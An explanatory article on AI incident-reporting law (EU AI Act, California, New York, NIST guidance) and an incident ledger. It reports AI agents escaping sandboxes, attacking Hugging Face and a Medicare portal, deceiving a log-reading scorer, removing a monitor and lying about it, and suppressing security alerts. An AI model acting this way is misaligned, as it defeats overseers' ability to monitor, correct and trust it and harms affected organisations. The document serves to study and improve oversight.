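These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

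### When an incident counts as serious

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this rule since 2 August 2026. High-risk systems have a separate reporting rule, Article 73, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on it does not cover general-purpose models.

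The Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, depends on what the incident leads to. There are four possibilities:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The agents' takeover of DseWiki doesn't clearly fit any of these. The operator lost hours to cleaning up, but nobody was hurt, and it is hard to call the damage to an almost disused wiki "serious harm to property". An agent that escapes its sandbox and does no damage is also outside the definition, even if its log is alarming.

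The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, goes further. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Other deadlines range from two days for critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Developers must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The five-day rule plainly applies to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It applies to the wiki incident only if writing to a site through a quirk in its software counts as a breach, which OpenAI disputes. The Commission received a report about the wiki incident but has not said whether OpenAI had to send one.

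The code requires a developer to set up ways of tracking relevant information before anything goes wrong because, as act legal explains, the signs that lead up to an incident are often scattered and easily lost. The developer must also watch outside sources such as news reports and incident databases, and give third parties a clear channel for reporting, according to *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Such a channel would have helped DseWiki's moderator only if the moderator had believed the usernames and known that OpenAI had one.

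The code is weaker on evidence. A first report only has to describe the material showing the model's involvement, so the AI Office would learn that logs exist without receiving them. The final report must include any related pattern of near misses, but a near miss on its own does not trigger a report. OpenAI's staff could have classed the 27 June alert about agents moving around the company's own network as a near miss and not reported it.

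It is also unclear whether the Act covers tests. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never planned to release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some lawyers disagree, and no court has ruled. Even if the official is right, a company would not have to report the warnings it received in the weeks before an escape.

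### California and New York

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed incident-reporting laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) observed in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. They are an injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model, an injury or death after the developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophe, which the laws set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

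Only the remaining kind can apply before anyone is hurt. It requires that the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, that it did so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and that the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the Hugging Face breach met all three conditions. The public did not yet know, for example, whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation found agents working hard to fool a scorer that they expected to read their logs, so the deception condition now looks easier to meet. The catastrophic risk condition is still hard to meet, because the breach injured nobody and the financial damage was limited.

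OpenAI disclosed two incidents in October that test the definition more directly. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, which relayed a report in The Verge, an Astra agent working on a coding task removed a monitor from the user's code and denied it when the user asked. In the other, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent suppressed automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, citing an old instruction not to send the team messages. An agent that turns off alerts is a very direct threat to oversight. But removing one monitor from one piece of software hardly shows a greater risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI could probably have lawfully kept both incidents to itself.

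| Rule | What triggers a report | Who decides first | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | One of four serious harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | The developer | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer that shows greater catastrophic risk | The developer, though members of the public can also report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
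| New York, RAISE Act | The same as California | The developer | 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |

California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. New York's deadline is much shorter, but under any of these rules the time limit starts only when the company knows about the incident, so the difference matters little if nobody has read the log. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal 54 days before the company's security team documented the break-in, and for most or all of that time a 72-hour limit would not have started.

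Arnold and Llerena also objected that the laws are circular. A company has to judge whether a model deceived anyone, or whether an episode shows more risk, before it owes the state a report, but the report is meant to provide the information needed to make such judgements. The report can contain little more than the date and a brief summary. They proposed that companies report whatever is most likely to change a government's understanding of the risks, including security failures that hurt nobody, and that agencies have the power to investigate.

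If a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has an incentive to assess less. The same incentive applies to searching logs. Anthropic went back to its logs, found a fourth break-in and had to explain it publicly, while a rival that never searched its logs would have had nothing to explain. Periodic reports stating how many logs a company searched, and how, would reduce this incentive.

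The United States already has a broader definition, but it is part of voluntary guidance. On 16 October the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling "control incidents". According to The Vanguard USA, the term covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits on a task or the measures that ensure human oversight. An action can qualify without hurting anyone, so the message board, the wiki and the suppressed alerts would probably all count.

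### Regulators who depend on the companies

An AI regulator that learns of incidents from company reports depends on information from the companies it oversees. Vaughan described the same dependence at NASA, where safety offices relied on information from the projects they oversaw.

Researchers proposed ways of reducing this dependence before agents were common. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), published by GovAI, assessed identifiers that would show whose agent was acting, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. With an identifier, DseWiki's moderator might have known that the strange accounts really did come from OpenAI, though an agent that had escaped its sandbox might not have carried one. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan pointed out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that incident reporting still relied largely on public data, so it left out an agent's chain of thought and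 browsing history, the most useful records for working out why something happened.

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers to obtain such records. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reported that the Commission had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures inadequate.

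Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the first requests asked what the companies had in place. Specific questions about incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic only on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Some reports in October had described the earlier requests as being about the summer's incidents. The November questions came 108 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved.

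Virkkunen said that the companies had been filing reports, as the law requires, but that the reports did not give the Commission an overall view. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

If she is right, the power to demand answers is limited even when backed by fines, because a company that has not read its logs can truthfully reply that it knows of no other incidents. Evaluating the model would not reveal any such incidents either, because a test shows what a model can do now, not what thousands of its agents did in June. The Commission would have to make the company search its logs, or send in people who could. An independent search would take substantial resources, as OpenAI's own review has.

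Legislators have had less success. The members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August got incomplete answers and had no immediate way to compel better ones. The documents that the Australian parliament received about the Medicare breach came from its own government, so they contained very little about what had happened inside OpenAI. In the US Senate, Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 29 September, S. 5601, that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report within 72 hours any security incident that poses an acute risk to national security. It has not become law, and most of the 2026 incidents would probably not meet its threshold.

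On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, made a simpler request, saying that his country and others wanted AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later, the Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reported the company's answer. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised to contact affected organizations at once when the company was "confident that we've identified something", but gave no timeline. This promise might not have brought earlier news of the Medicare breach, because OpenAI decides when it is confident. Lehane had a fair point that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to hear straight away. A short first notice followed by a fuller report, as in the EU's code, would satisfy both.

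Lehane also suggested modelling the rules on those for reporting software vulnerabilities. The Medicare case shows the risk of copying them too closely, since Australian staff handled OpenAI's email about an intrusion as a report of a software weakness.

OpenAI has written its own rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The framework covers how OpenAI tracks, investigates and discloses such cases. It may produce more detail than the state laws require, but OpenAI chooses which cases to disclose, and outsiders have no list of those it left out.

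### Manifold's ledger of incidents

Without a complete official record, outsiders have had to count what companies choose to publish. In October 2026 Manifold Security, an AI security company, released the Agent Incident Ledger, a list of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. It contained 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, including sandbox escapes and attacks on software suppliers. Manifold sorted them by how they came to light.

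| How the incident came to light | Number | Share of the 59 |
|---|---|---|
| A control caught it | 11 | 19% |
| Someone found it in a later review | 18 | 31% |
| Someone noticed after damage | 16 | 27% |
| An outsider reported it | 8 | 14% |
| The disclosure does not say | 6 | 10% |

Later review was the most common way of finding incidents, which means evidence was often available well before anyone used it. Controls caught about one incident in five, excluding the six unexplained cases.

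That fraction does not measure how well controls work. When a monitor stops an agent early and nothing happens, the company usually has no reason to publish anything, so the ledger is bound to miss many successes. It also misses every incident that nobody has noticed, and those are all failures. These omissions bias the fraction in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The searches that OpenAI and Anthropic made after the Hugging Face breach may also have increased the number of incidents found by later review, in which case the ledger partly reflects one unusual summer.

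The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. This figure is probably too low, because a list compiled in October could include an August 2026 incident only if the company disclosed it quickly. The list omits incidents from the same month that companies disclose later or never.

Manifold found that companies publish very little about each incident. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12 percent gave the exact model and version. This finding agrees with what Arnold and Llerena said about the Hugging Face breach. Manifold chose the categories itself and has a commercial interest, since worrying figures help sell its products, but every case on its list is public, so readers can recheck the classification.

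The 70-day median also combines delays with different causes. In the Medicare case, which took 97 days to become public, the evidence first sat unread, and then OpenAI took time to gather facts. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a legal deadline would shorten the second. Arnold and Llerena wanted companies to disclose how long a breach lasted before they detected it and whether they had seen similar incidents before. The nine items in a report under the EU's code include the incident's start and end dates but not the date the company detected it. A company could therefore complete every item without revealing that the evidence had sat in its logs for months.
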